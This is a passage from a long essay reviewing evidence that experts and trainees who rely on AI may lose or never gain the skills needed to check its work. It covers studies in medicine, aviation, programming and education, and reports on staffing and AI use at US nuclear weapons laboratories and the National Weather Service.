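A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also kept switching between working with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates did even better. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the data came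 from a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which might hide some loss of skill.

A simpler explanation for the Norwegian result is that the experienced doctors there never came to rely on the AI, so taking it away had little effect. The AI didn't raise their detection rate while they were using it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have disliked it. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps, so it could have missed a decline limited to those. The confidence interval is also consistent with a modest loss of skill.

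*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter from February 2026, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. The cancer rate there was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. However, the hospital didn't assign patients at random, so the rooms without AI may have received more patients with cancer.

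Together, these studies make it doubtful that using a detection tool for a few months generally damages an expert's skill, but they don't rule out damage in people who depend on the tool heavily.

### Accountants, and what professionals fear

Reporting on the subject has been less cautious. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a feature that first appeared in Nature in June 2026, presents the Polish study as evidence of how quickly AI can erode people's skills. It doesn't mention the Norwegian or Japanese results. It also describes an experiment with programmers, but that experiment tested what people learned from a new task, not whether they lost an old skill.

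Its most relevant other example is a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated accounting system without AI for more than a decade. By the time their firm removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers one group in one workplace, but ten years is a more realistic timescale for an institution than three months. The result also fits the pilot research, since accounting consists largely of remembering procedures and keeping track of where one is in them.

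The same feature cites a survey in which 70 per cent of US nurses and 77 per cent of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Pilots have reported losing skills to automation for decades. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 43 per cent of pilots in a 1998 Australian report said their manual skills had declined after they moved to more automated aircraft.

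The pilots were at least describing a change they thought had already happened, while the nurses and physicians were describing a fear, which could come from reading about the Polish study. Neither measures skill, and people aren't necessarily good judges of whether they have lost it. Most of the 747 pilots said they hardly ever flew without the autopilot and flight director, yet they flew competently without them when tested. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes waves of deskilling "crashing into almost every line of work", but the only measured loss among trained experts that it cites is the one in Poland.

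### Doing the work and noticing a wrong answer

Nearly all of this research measures how well experts perform without AI. The worry about critical science is that experts won't notice when the AI they are using is wrong. Working without AI and catching its errors are different abilities, and an expert could lose one and keep much of the other.

In colonoscopy, the skill of finding adenomas unaided partly overlaps with the skill of checking the AI's work. A doctor may be able to recognize a false alarm by looking again at the marked spot, but can find an adenoma that the software missed only by searching the bowel as carefully as if there were no software. A fall in unaided detection is therefore a reasonable warning that doctors will miss more of what the AI misses, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will reject its false alarms.

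Casner and colleagues came closer to testing the ability that matters. They secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about broken instruments, then introduced three failures. In two, the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter was wrong, but the pilot could find the fault by comparing it with the others in the cockpit, which were right. In the third, every airspeed reading was wrong in the same way, so the pilot could find the fault only by realising that the speed didn't fit the rest of the flight. Recognising instrument failures was among the tasks the pilots had trouble with. But the study had no comparison group of pilots who had kept in practice, so it can't show how much of the trouble came from automation.

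In the mammography experiment on automation bias, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did. This offers indirect support for the idea that a radiologist who loses skill will catch fewer wrong suggestions, because the experiment compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone whose skill was fading.

How closely the ability to check work is linked to the ability to do it probably depends on the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complicated cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, although the model alone scored 92 per cent. According to the review, the physicians couldn't easily tell when to trust the model because checking a diagnosis of this kind takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trial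 didn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, physicians who lost the ability to make such diagnoses would also lose the ability to check them.

Even experts who have kept their skills cannot catch some errors. The same review describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. An outside evaluation using data on more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard to notice how badly a program performs overall without data on many patients.

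A better experiment would randomly assign experts to work with or without AI for a year or more. Researchers would test them before and after on how well they did the job alone and how many planted AI errors they caught. Budzyń and colleagues have asked for randomised trials of unaided performance, but a trial that measured only this would omit the ability to catch AI errors, which matters most for checking AI's work.

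### How far this applies to scientists

Much scientific work resembles the tasks that pilots found hard. A physicist following a long calculation has to remember which approximations apply and notice when a number looks odd. The pilot studies suggest that such skills need regular practice, even when people once learned them well. The results on hand control, which are more relevant to laboratory technique, are somewhat more encouraging.

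The colonoscopy results are harder to apply to scientific work. Finding a growth in a moving image is a narrow visual task that a doctor may repeat many times a week, whereas a scientist may face a particular modelling decision only twice a year. The software in these studies did only that task, and the doctors still handled the camera and made the decisions. A language model can write the code, choose the statistical method and draft the conclusions of the same project. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic because of calculators, from broad deskilling across connected abilities such as reasoning, writing and judgement. They think language models could cause the broad kind, which would be worse because people also need those abilities to evaluate the model's output. Their argument is plausible, but the colonoscopy studies can't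 test it.

Scientists may also be better protected from losing skill than pilots or doctors in some ways. They can often take an hour to think about a result, and many of them enjoy working things out for themselves. A scientist who argues with an AI about its assumptions may get more practice than one who only reads its reports, much as an attentive pilot may keep more skill than one whose mind wanders. How much practice scientists still get probably depends on their deadlines and on how much AI output each of them has to approve.

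A loss of skill would also be harder to detect among scientists. Pilots have to pass regular simulator checks, and clinics can count the adenomas their doctors find. Most research groups probably have no record of how well their members did similar tasks before AI, so they would have no baseline for checking a suspected decline.

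## Do people who learn with AI become able to check it?

The pilots and doctors in those studies had learned their jobs before a machine took over part of the work. People who start a scientific career now may never do that part themselves and so may never learn the skill, a risk called never-skilling. An expert whose skills fade may notice that a task has become harder, but when a newcomer never had the skill, neither they nor their supervisor has an earlier performance to compare with.

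### What routine work teaches

Laboratories give beginners a lot of dull work, such as cleaning data, debugging code and repeating published results. AI can now do much of this, but the work also trains judgement. Someone who cleans raw data learns to recognise the readings of a broken instrument. Someone who debugs a program guesses what is wrong and often finds out within minutes whether the guess was right, and critical science rarely offers such quick feedback later on. Repeating a known result may be the best training, because a student whose answer differs from the published one has probably made a mistake and has to find it.

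Bisht and colleagues give examples from chemistry. People who work in a laboratory learn which ingredients vary between suppliers and which published procedures need adjustments that nobody wrote down. They also learn to recognise a result that looks too clean. Reading papers is a poor substitute, since journals mostly print what worked.

In economics, beginners often do this kind of work as research assistants. They prepare datasets, program the analysis and produce early results. The pay is modest, but the job also trains them and earns them a reference, according to Wallsten (2026) in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* An economist who gives those tasks to AI saves the pay at once, but can easily overlook the loss of training because it was a by-product of the work.

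Something similar happened in surgery before generative AI existed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) recounts how surgical robots let the senior surgeon control the procedure from a console, with less need for a trainee's help. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find their own ways to practise.

Some chores teach nothing. A student who spends a week looking for a missing bracket would probably have learned more by giving the problem to an AI and spending the week on physics. We need experiments to find out which kinds of AI help harm learning, and most of the good ones so far are about programming and schoolwork.

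### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the most often cited experiment on this subject. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. One randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct answer on request, and the other group had none. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. It focused on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, which Shen and Tamkin considered the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code.

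The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI users finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The people without AI had made more mistakes with Trio and had to fix them, which may be why they were better at debugging afterwards.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, also breaks down the results by how people used the assistant:

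| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking it one or two questions, then left all the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
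| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took slightly less time. Those who let the AI do their debugging and checking were the slowest and learned the least. But people chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The groups are also tiny. Engineer's Codex, a programming blog, points out that the 86 per cent figure comes from two people.

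The same blog objects that the quiz favoured people who had worked by hand, because it had no code-writing questions, and that a 35-minute tutorial tells us little about how skills form. The missing questions matter less here, because checking code mostly means reading it and finding its faults. The short duration is a more serious problem, since nobody knows whether the AI group would have caught up within a month.

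Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand code they have just produced. They asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students had an AI agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and made fewer errors, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. However, they did not clearly do worse when asked how the website would change if a piece of code changed. This type of question may be the closest to what a checker does, so the gap in checking ability could be smaller than the overall result suggests.

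In the same study, among students who used the agent, those who knew little about web programming wrote code as accurate as that of the stronger students, but understood it less. Among students who used the chatbot, the stronger ones wrote better code. This should worry supervisors, because the agent removed the difference in code quality that they would normally use to tell who needs help. Karamanis described the same problem in his parable about Alice and Bob, but he had no data for it.

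### A chatbot that gives hints

If AI harms learning by doing people's practice for them, an AI that doesn't do so should cause less harm. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this in a Turkish high school. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the study involved nearly 1,000 students in three groups. During math practice sessions, one group could use GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which included guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

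GPT Base raised students' grades on the practice problems by 48 per cent compared with the group without AI, but their exam grades were 17 per cent lower. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a crutch. GPT Tutor also raised practice grades, and students who used it largely avoided the drop in exam grades.

This is stronger evidence than the Trio experiment, because far more people took part and the researchers decided which kind of AI each group got. It shows that a tool's design can matter. However, GPT Tutor mainly avoided making students worse. Their practice grades improved, but their exam grades didn't improve comparably, so judging by the practice sessions would have overestimated how much students learned from either chatbot.

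### When explanations and practice help

Later trials have had less consistent results. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated their review of AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and 42 of those studied tools for students. They concluded that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when it does their work for them, but that neither use consistently improves learning.

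Several of the trials they describe found real benefits:

- **Undergraduates in the United States.** Researchers gave 211 students an unfamiliar technical topic to learn, with either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately afterwards and still knew more a week later. The gains lasted better among students who had used the AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays.
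- **Schoolchildren in Sierra Leone.** Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with set objectives and class discussions. Among 1,423 pupils, it raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more.
- **Graduate students in data science.** In a debugging exercise, 97 students wrote hints about faulty code. Those who saw the AI's hints only after writing their own became better at identifying the errors during the exercise, but they did no better than the others on a later test.

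Other students remembered less after using AI. When 85 business students in Brazil prepared a presentation, those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it instead of 5.8, but scored lower than the rest on a surprise test 45 days later. Hints also don't always teach more than answers. In one trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer with an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot made them work through hints first. Perhaps a good explanation matters more than whether the answer comes with it.

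Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether the gains last. Nearly all the trials measured test scores, essays or code. Someone who does well in an exam probably has a better chance of catching an AI's mistake in the same subject, but the mammography results suggest that even people who know the subject often accept wrong suggestions.

### What happens over months and years

To study longer periods, Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice on the website Codeforces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT came out, ordinary users who showed more of these signs improved slightly less, by about 6 per cent of the average gain. People who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Some newer contestants did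 better in the finals the more their practice had shifted towards these signs, though that could be chance.

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. This is plausible, but talented programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt, with or without AI.

He also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, who are closer to scientists than schoolchildren are. AI improved the documents they drafted with it. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never used the AI. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or badly. The researchers thought that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If the same is true in science, the same training programme could produce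 a few young scientists who are excellent at checking AI's work and many who are poor at it.

In some cases, people have also clearly learned from machines. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, though the very best players didn't improve. When an AI assistant at a call centre broke down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The chess computer replaced an opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves. A student who has an AI write an analysis doesn't get the equivalent practice.

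### Trainee scientists

The evidence on people training to be scientists is much thinner. Most of it comes from surveys of use and opinions, which don't measure skill. In January 2026, Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of universities report AI use among doctoral students* described a survey of 217 European universities. More than two-thirds said their doctoral students used AI in their research, and a quarter didn't know whether they did. The universities that didn't know are also unlikely to know which parts of the research their students still practise.

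In 2025, the journal Nature surveyed almost 3,800 doctoral students about their experiences. According to an article reposted by Briefly, 65 per cent feared that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills, and 81 per cent didn't fully trust it, though three-quarters thought it could help students work more efficiently. The respondents came from 107 countries (Powell, 2025, *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape*), so the worry isn't specific to one university system. One researcher in the reposted article remembers reading, practising and retrying for hours as an undergraduate, and thinks AI has made students lazy. Older researchers have probably said much the same about every generation of students, so this opinion is weak evidence of a decline.

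In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) ran detection software on the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who had earned American doctorates in science and engineering since 2019. The software found no AI writing before 2023, but flagged 29 per cent of dissertations in 2026. Fewer than 5 per cent of that year's dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Graduates whose dissertations were flagged were less likely than others from the same programme and year to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry.

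Gross and colleagues argue that writing matters for training because people often discover faults in their logic when they have to state an idea precisely. That seems right, but a student may do every calculation unaided and then ask an AI to improve the English. AI writing was more common among students from countries where English isn't the main language. The difference in careers doesn't show that AI made anyone a worse scientist. Students who already planned to leave academia may have cared less about their dissertation and used AI for more of it.

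Accounts from laboratories mostly show the advantage of already being an expert. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of two US national laboratories, describes a computer scientist who wrote up a theorem with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The scientist noticed that the AI had left out earlier work, and corrected a false assumption in its proof. Emami and colleagues think that someone without this expertise would probably have failed or produced a misleading paper. They also warn that AI may deskill junior researchers in particular, but the main experiment they cite for this is Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers.

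Interviews with junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest another way training could suffer. In 12 of 13 accounts, the developers no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered those questions, though they still asked about the project's conventions and overall structure. This saves the senior colleagues time and may leave more of it for harder questions. But a simple question can lead an experienced person to mention something the beginner didn't know to ask about, which is how some builders of the TEA laser learned what the papers had left out.

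### Who still gets the junior jobs

Never-skilling can also happen because nobody hires beginners. In economics, AI's effect on the hiring of research assistants seems modest so far. Wallsten had AI models read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research issued from 2018 to October 2026. Research assistants were thanked in 40 per cent of papers before ChatGPT and 37 per cent afterwards. Among the papers that listed any assistants, the number per paper stayed the same.

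A larger change appeared in the bureau's small series on statistical methods. In 2026, researchers thanked an assistant in only 2 of the series' 28 papers and disclosed using AI in 8, mostly for drafting and coding. Wallsten picked out this series after looking at every programme, so the change may be partly due to chance. Elsewhere, the decline in thanks didn't match where researchers disclosed using AI. Acknowledgments depend on manners as well as hiring, and most papers appear long after the assistants did their work, so the data may not yet show the effect of the latest models.

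Doctoral admissions have fallen much more sharply, but AI doesn't seem to be the main cause. AAU, an association of leading research universities, reports that admissions at 55 of its members were 15 per cent lower in autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Applications from international students fell by 21 per cent, while those from American students rose by 3 per cent. Political Wire's *Research Universities Are Admitting Fewer Ph.D.s* (2026) quotes the New York Times, which blames the decline partly on unpredictable federal funding. Funding problems are also driving away people who have already started. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the funding changes of early 2025. Barely half expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months before.

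AI is often hard to separate from the other reasons for a cut. Dartmouth College has paused admissions to its doctoral programme in mathematics, which usually takes seven to nine students a year. The official reason is a review of the department. D’Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, notes that the college is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending, and argues that AI makes such programmes more necessary. In a Chinese news report, 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), an unnamed professor in the department gives federal funding and the college's priorities as the main reasons, but adds that administrators now want to know why they should keep training mathematicians in this way when AI is advancing so quickly. Even if AI did not cause the pause, it could make reopening admissions harder to justify.

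### Why staffing figures show the problem late

Suppose a country has 100 experts in a critical field. Each year 4 per cent of them leave and four trainees qualify, so the number stays at 100. Training takes ten years, and nobody drops out. The government then decides that AI can do the junior work and stops taking on trainees. Twenty years later it reverses the decision.

| Year | Event | Trainees | Experts |
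|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intake stops | 40 | 100 |
| 10 | The last trainees have qualified | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | Intake restarts | 0 | about 66 |
| 30 | The first new trainees are about to qualify | 40 | about 44 |

For ten years, the number of experts doesn't change, because people who started earlier are still qualifying. After that, 4 per cent leave each year and nobody replaces them, which leaves 100 × 0.96¹⁰, or about 66, by year 20. If the intake restarts then, the first new experts qualify ten years later, when the number has fallen to 100 × 0.96²⁰, or about 44. A minister who looked only at the number of experts would miss the problem for the first decade, even though the number of trainees falls from the first year.

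Recovery would also be slow. With four people qualifying each year, the country would need about another 42 years to get back to 90 experts. Doubling the intake would restore all 100 about 11 years after the first larger class qualified, but each remaining expert would have to train nearly two people at a time. Previously, there were more than two experts for every trainee.

AI might shorten the training, though Isola (2026) doubts it. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, he tells his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it always has, because the human brain can only learn so fast. He may be too pessimistic, given the trials in which AI explanations helped. But even if training after the restart took seven years instead of ten, the number of experts would still fall to about 50.

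Real institutions can fare worse than the one in this example, because experts who joined together often retire together, as the weapons designers with test experience did. Staffing figures also don't show the loss of checking ability if the intake continues but AI does the trainees' practice for them. Suppose everyone who starts from year 0 onward qualifies on schedule without learning to check the AI's work. In year 30 the institution would still have 100 experts on staff, but only about 44 of them could check that work.

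## Are high-stakes institutions replacing scientists with AI?

The imaginary country in that example ran short of experts because its government decided AI could do the junior work. US agencies responsible for nuclear weapons, reactors and storm warnings have also lost many experienced people since 2025, but mostly for other reasons. The Trump administration froze hiring and offered staff money to leave, and many near retirement did. Officials then turned to AI to help the remaining staff.

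The reason for a vacancy doesn't change how much work the remaining staff can check, but it affects whether the vacancy is filled. An agency that lost people to a hiring freeze may replace them when the freeze ends, but one whose managers think AI has made those people unnecessary probably won't. At institutions that add AI without losing anybody, the main risk is that staff slowly lose skills or never learn them.

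### Fewer people to oversee the weapons laboratories

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (October 2026) reports that NNSA's federal workforce shrank by 236 people, or 11.9 per cent, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 to the second quarter of fiscal 2026. The federal employees, who include nuclear engineers and contract specialists, oversee about 70,000 contractor staff. Laboratory scientists among those contractors design the warheads, so the decline in federal staff doesn't show whether the country has fewer weapons designers.

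NNSA shrank because it hired very few people and because more of its staff left, mostly by retiring or resigning. It limited hiring and stopped its workforce planning in response to presidential directives. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, adds that the hiring freeze exempted national security jobs. Even so, NNSA hired only 35 people over four quarters in which 256 left. Of those who left, 112 had accepted a government-wide offer of paid leave followed by resignation or retirement. GAO counted no formal layoffs ("reductions in force") at NNSA, but 45 of the 669 people who had left since the 2023 fiscal year left involuntarily. The agency's budget for salaries and expenses rose.

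In this case, AI is only a proposed remedy for the loss of experts. NNSA officials told GAO that they hoped technology and AI would make them more efficient, but that their staff's expertise and the restrictions on classified work limited the use of these tools. An agency that has lost experts may struggle to use AI to make up for the loss.

The losses were uneven, as these figures from Bureaucracy Times show:

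| Part of NNSA's federal workforce | Decline |
|---|---|
| Mission-critical occupations | 13.6% (from 983 to 849) |
| Environment, Safety and Health office | 24% (from 79 to 60) |
| Nevada field office | about 21% |
| Los Alamos field office | about 18% |
| Field office at Y-12, a uranium plant | about 15% |

According to the GAO report, officials said that civil service reductions had forced them to scale back some oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials (Newhouse, 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). At one field office, the staff who oversee security shrank by about 40 per cent.

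Each federal overseer also has more contractors to oversee. In May 2024, GAO counted about 1,800 federal staff for more than 55,000 contractor employees, or roughly one for every 31. There are now 1,755 federal staff for about 70,000 contractors, or about one for every 40. This leaves less capacity for checking, however skilled the remaining staff are, but it mostly affects checks on safety, security and spending. Scientists at the laboratories do most of the work of the annual warhead assessment, so it would be up to them to notice a faulty simulation.

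NNSA was already short of staff. Its administrator told Congress in 2023 about high attrition and a limited pool of applicants. NNSA estimated in one study that it would ideally have the equivalent of 2,369 full-time federal employees by fiscal 2026, about 600 more than it has. If AI now does some of the work those additional employees would have done, it may be filling jobs that NNSA had been unable to fill.

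### AI on the laboratories' classified computers

The laboratories seem to be adding AI to a stable or growing workforce. Contractor staff rose from more than 55,000 to about 70,000, so it is unlikely that AI is replacing people generally. But the total includes staff at the production plants, so it could have risen even if a small specialty shrank, such as warhead design, which only a few dozen people can do.

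In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories share the machine and planned to use it for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) said its laboratories were already using AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve experimental design and run their facilities.

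Three months later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) gives the mission's initial budget as $320 million and its aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. That aim is compatible with producing twice as much with the same staff or the same amount with half the staff.

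Vox's reporter visited Los Alamos in January 2026 and found scientists relaxed about their increasing reliance on AI for their most ambitious research. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Sandia Lab News (2026) reported that 8,573 people at Sandia answered a one-question poll about using AI at work, and 79 per cent saw at least some benefit. Neither the interviews nor the poll measured whether anyone had become better or worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

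Los Alamos has replaced people with machines before. In 1943, the physicists Richard Feynman and Nicholas Metropolis raced IBM punch-card machines against a team of people with desk calculators, many of them scientists' wives. The two sides were level for two days, until the people got tired and the machines pulled ahead. Machines eventually took over these calculations, with no obvious harm to the laboratory's physics. But the machines did only arithmetic, while physicists still chose the equations and decided whether the answers made sense. Today's AI models can help with both of those tasks.

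### Agents that design fusion capsules

Livermore has built AI agents that take over more of the designer's work. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs fuel capsules like those used at NIF, the laboratory's giant laser. A person states a goal in plain English. A planning agent divides up the work, another agent edits the input for the simulation program, and a third runs jobs on the supercomputer. A design agent looks for better capsules.

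The system avoids running a full simulation for every idea by training an emulator, a neural network that imitates the simulation program but runs much faster. Training it typically takes about 3,000 simulations. In one demonstration, the design agent tested 20 capsules per round on the emulator and used images of the fuel's temperature and density to work out what to change. By the ninth round, every capsule it tried passed the threshold for ignition.

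Nobody built any of these capsules. The agent's designs succeeded only in an imitation of a simulation, and the simulation itself only approximates a real implosion. Simulations had also predicted success for NIF's failed first campaign, so designs like these need to be tested in experiments before anyone relies on them. Shachar and colleagues say they achieved only "simulated ignition" and that a more traditional optimisation method would also have worked on this problem.

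They also describe work that people still do. A capsule that produces the most energy on paper may fail if one layer is slightly too thick, so a designer almost always has to weigh several plausible goals against one another. The researchers gave each agent a fixed set of tools because they found this more reliable than letting it write its own code. This should prevent some errors, but it doesn't help if the simulation program leaves out something important.

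Experienced designers can use such a system to explore far more ideas than before. Beginners who started with it would not get practice preparing inputs by hand or seeing runs fail.

### How engineers checked Aires Tide

The Genesis Mission's first finished product was Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, decide where to put parts such as sensors, and help it withstand heat and stress. The team designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, which would normally have taken about two years.

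Besides using AI, the team saved time by 3D printing the 11-foot metal structure, which took less than six days. NNSA (2026) says the result was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing, but going from two years to five months is only about five times faster. The two comparisons may cover different stages of the work, and both come from organisations that were advertising the project.

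The checking was better than in the fusion study. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* quotes Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, describing the process. The team connected the AI to its engineers' simulation tools. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and presented a range of options to the engineers. They then tested the vehicle in wind tunnels. In May 2026 they dropped two smaller versions from a balloon about 32,000 feet above the Utah desert, while sensors measured shock and vibration. They recovered one for further study.

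So people with relevant training looked at the options, and physical tests could have proved them wrong. NNSA called both flights successful, though its announcement doesn't compare the measurements with predictions from the AI or the simulations. The drops were also a limited test, because a vehicle released at 32,000 feet doesn't get nearly as hot as one returning from space. Confidence in the full-sized design's heat resistance must therefore rest mainly on simulations and ground tests.

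Aires Tide is also a low-stakes project for trying AI. Sandia built it to demonstrate a concept and doesn't intend to put it into production. If it breaks up, engineers lose a fairly cheap vehicle and learn something. They can't fly and explode a complete warhead, so success with Aires Tide is better evidence that AI can speed up engineering that can be tested than that it can safely help certify a weapon.

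Turner thinks the engineers benefit too. He says they no longer have to spend 99 per cent of their time setting up different cases, and can do the engineering they enjoy. This is probably a clear gain for people who already understand those cases.

### What NNSA has promised

NNSA says AI will not replace its experts. Its administrator, Williams (2026), writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that AI can assist decision-makers but can never take the place of their expertise or responsibility. He adds that people can't just tell an AI to design a nuclear weapon and expect anything useful.

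Williams's promise is about who makes the decisions, so a laboratory could keep it even if half as many scientists approved twice as many AI-generated designs. He gives no minimum number of experts and no rule about how much of the AI's work they must examine. His statement also comes in a passage that mostly reassures readers about AI launching nuclear weapons, which is a different worry.

Williams's plans for the weapons could make checking harder. He wants the laboratories to use AI to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production, so that the United States can quickly field weapons tailored to new threats. Designers would have less relevant test data for a new weapon than for a refurbished one, so they would depend more on judgement at a time when their managers want faster answers.

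### Hurricane forecasts and the weather service

The case that AI outperforms experts is stronger in weather forecasting, because everyone soon finds out which forecast was right. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares a Google DeepMind model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model had predicted that season's storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent five days ahead. It had predicted the storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts.

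The center's forecasters also use this model. They rank it among their best tools, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), by the news agency AFP. Judging by Lowry's figures, they might have predicted tracks better by copying the AI more often. But they had to decide how much to trust it before they knew how well it would perform, and part of one season is a short record for storms that are rare and differ greatly from one another.

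None of this explains the job losses at the National Weather Service, which warns Americans about dangerous weather. Those losses were part of the administration's wider cuts. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people at the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), were fired or accepted buyouts in 2025. The weather service itself lost more than 600 employees, about 15 per cent of its staff.

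The National Weather Service has since tried to replace the staff it lost with people. Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*, writes that the service got permission to hire 450 employees and had hired about 274 by June 2026. It still had over 300 fewer employees than at the start of 2025. The hiring suggests that the agency doesn't believe AI has made forecasters unnecessary.

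But a new employee can't immediately replace someone with decades of experience. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* describes most of the new positions as entry-level. Many of those who left took early retirement, including engineers and technicians who maintained the radar network. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired from NOAA in 2025 after 35 years, told Harvey that he also worries about who will mentor the newcomers. They will start their careers with very good AI forecasts, but with fewer colleagues who can tell them when a forecast shouldn't be trusted.

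It isn't clear whether the staff losses have made forecasts worse. On 13 April 2026, tornadoes hit Kansas after the local office had predicted no chance of them that afternoon. Several weather balloons in the region had launched late or not at all that morning, possibly because of staff shortages. In March, deadly storms struck southern Michigan without a tornado watch. Gerard has calculated that the service's global weather model became less accurate between 2024 and 2025.

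A spokesperson for the service says there is no evidence that its models have got worse. Tornado forecasts sometimes fail in well-staffed years too, and experts told Harvey that the service had accurately predicted the deadly Texas floods of 2025, when many offices were understaffed. The service hasn't done the detailed study that Gerard says it would take to find out whether changes in balloon launches have affected the models.

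Better AI wouldn't remove the need for people to launch balloons, repair radars and decide when to issue a warning. An AI model has to start from measurements of the current weather, so a shortage of technicians could make its forecasts worse too. Unlike a weapons laboratory, though, the weather service can score its forecasters and its AI against the same storms every season, so it would probably notice if either got much worse at routine forecasts.

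### Reactor and drug regulators

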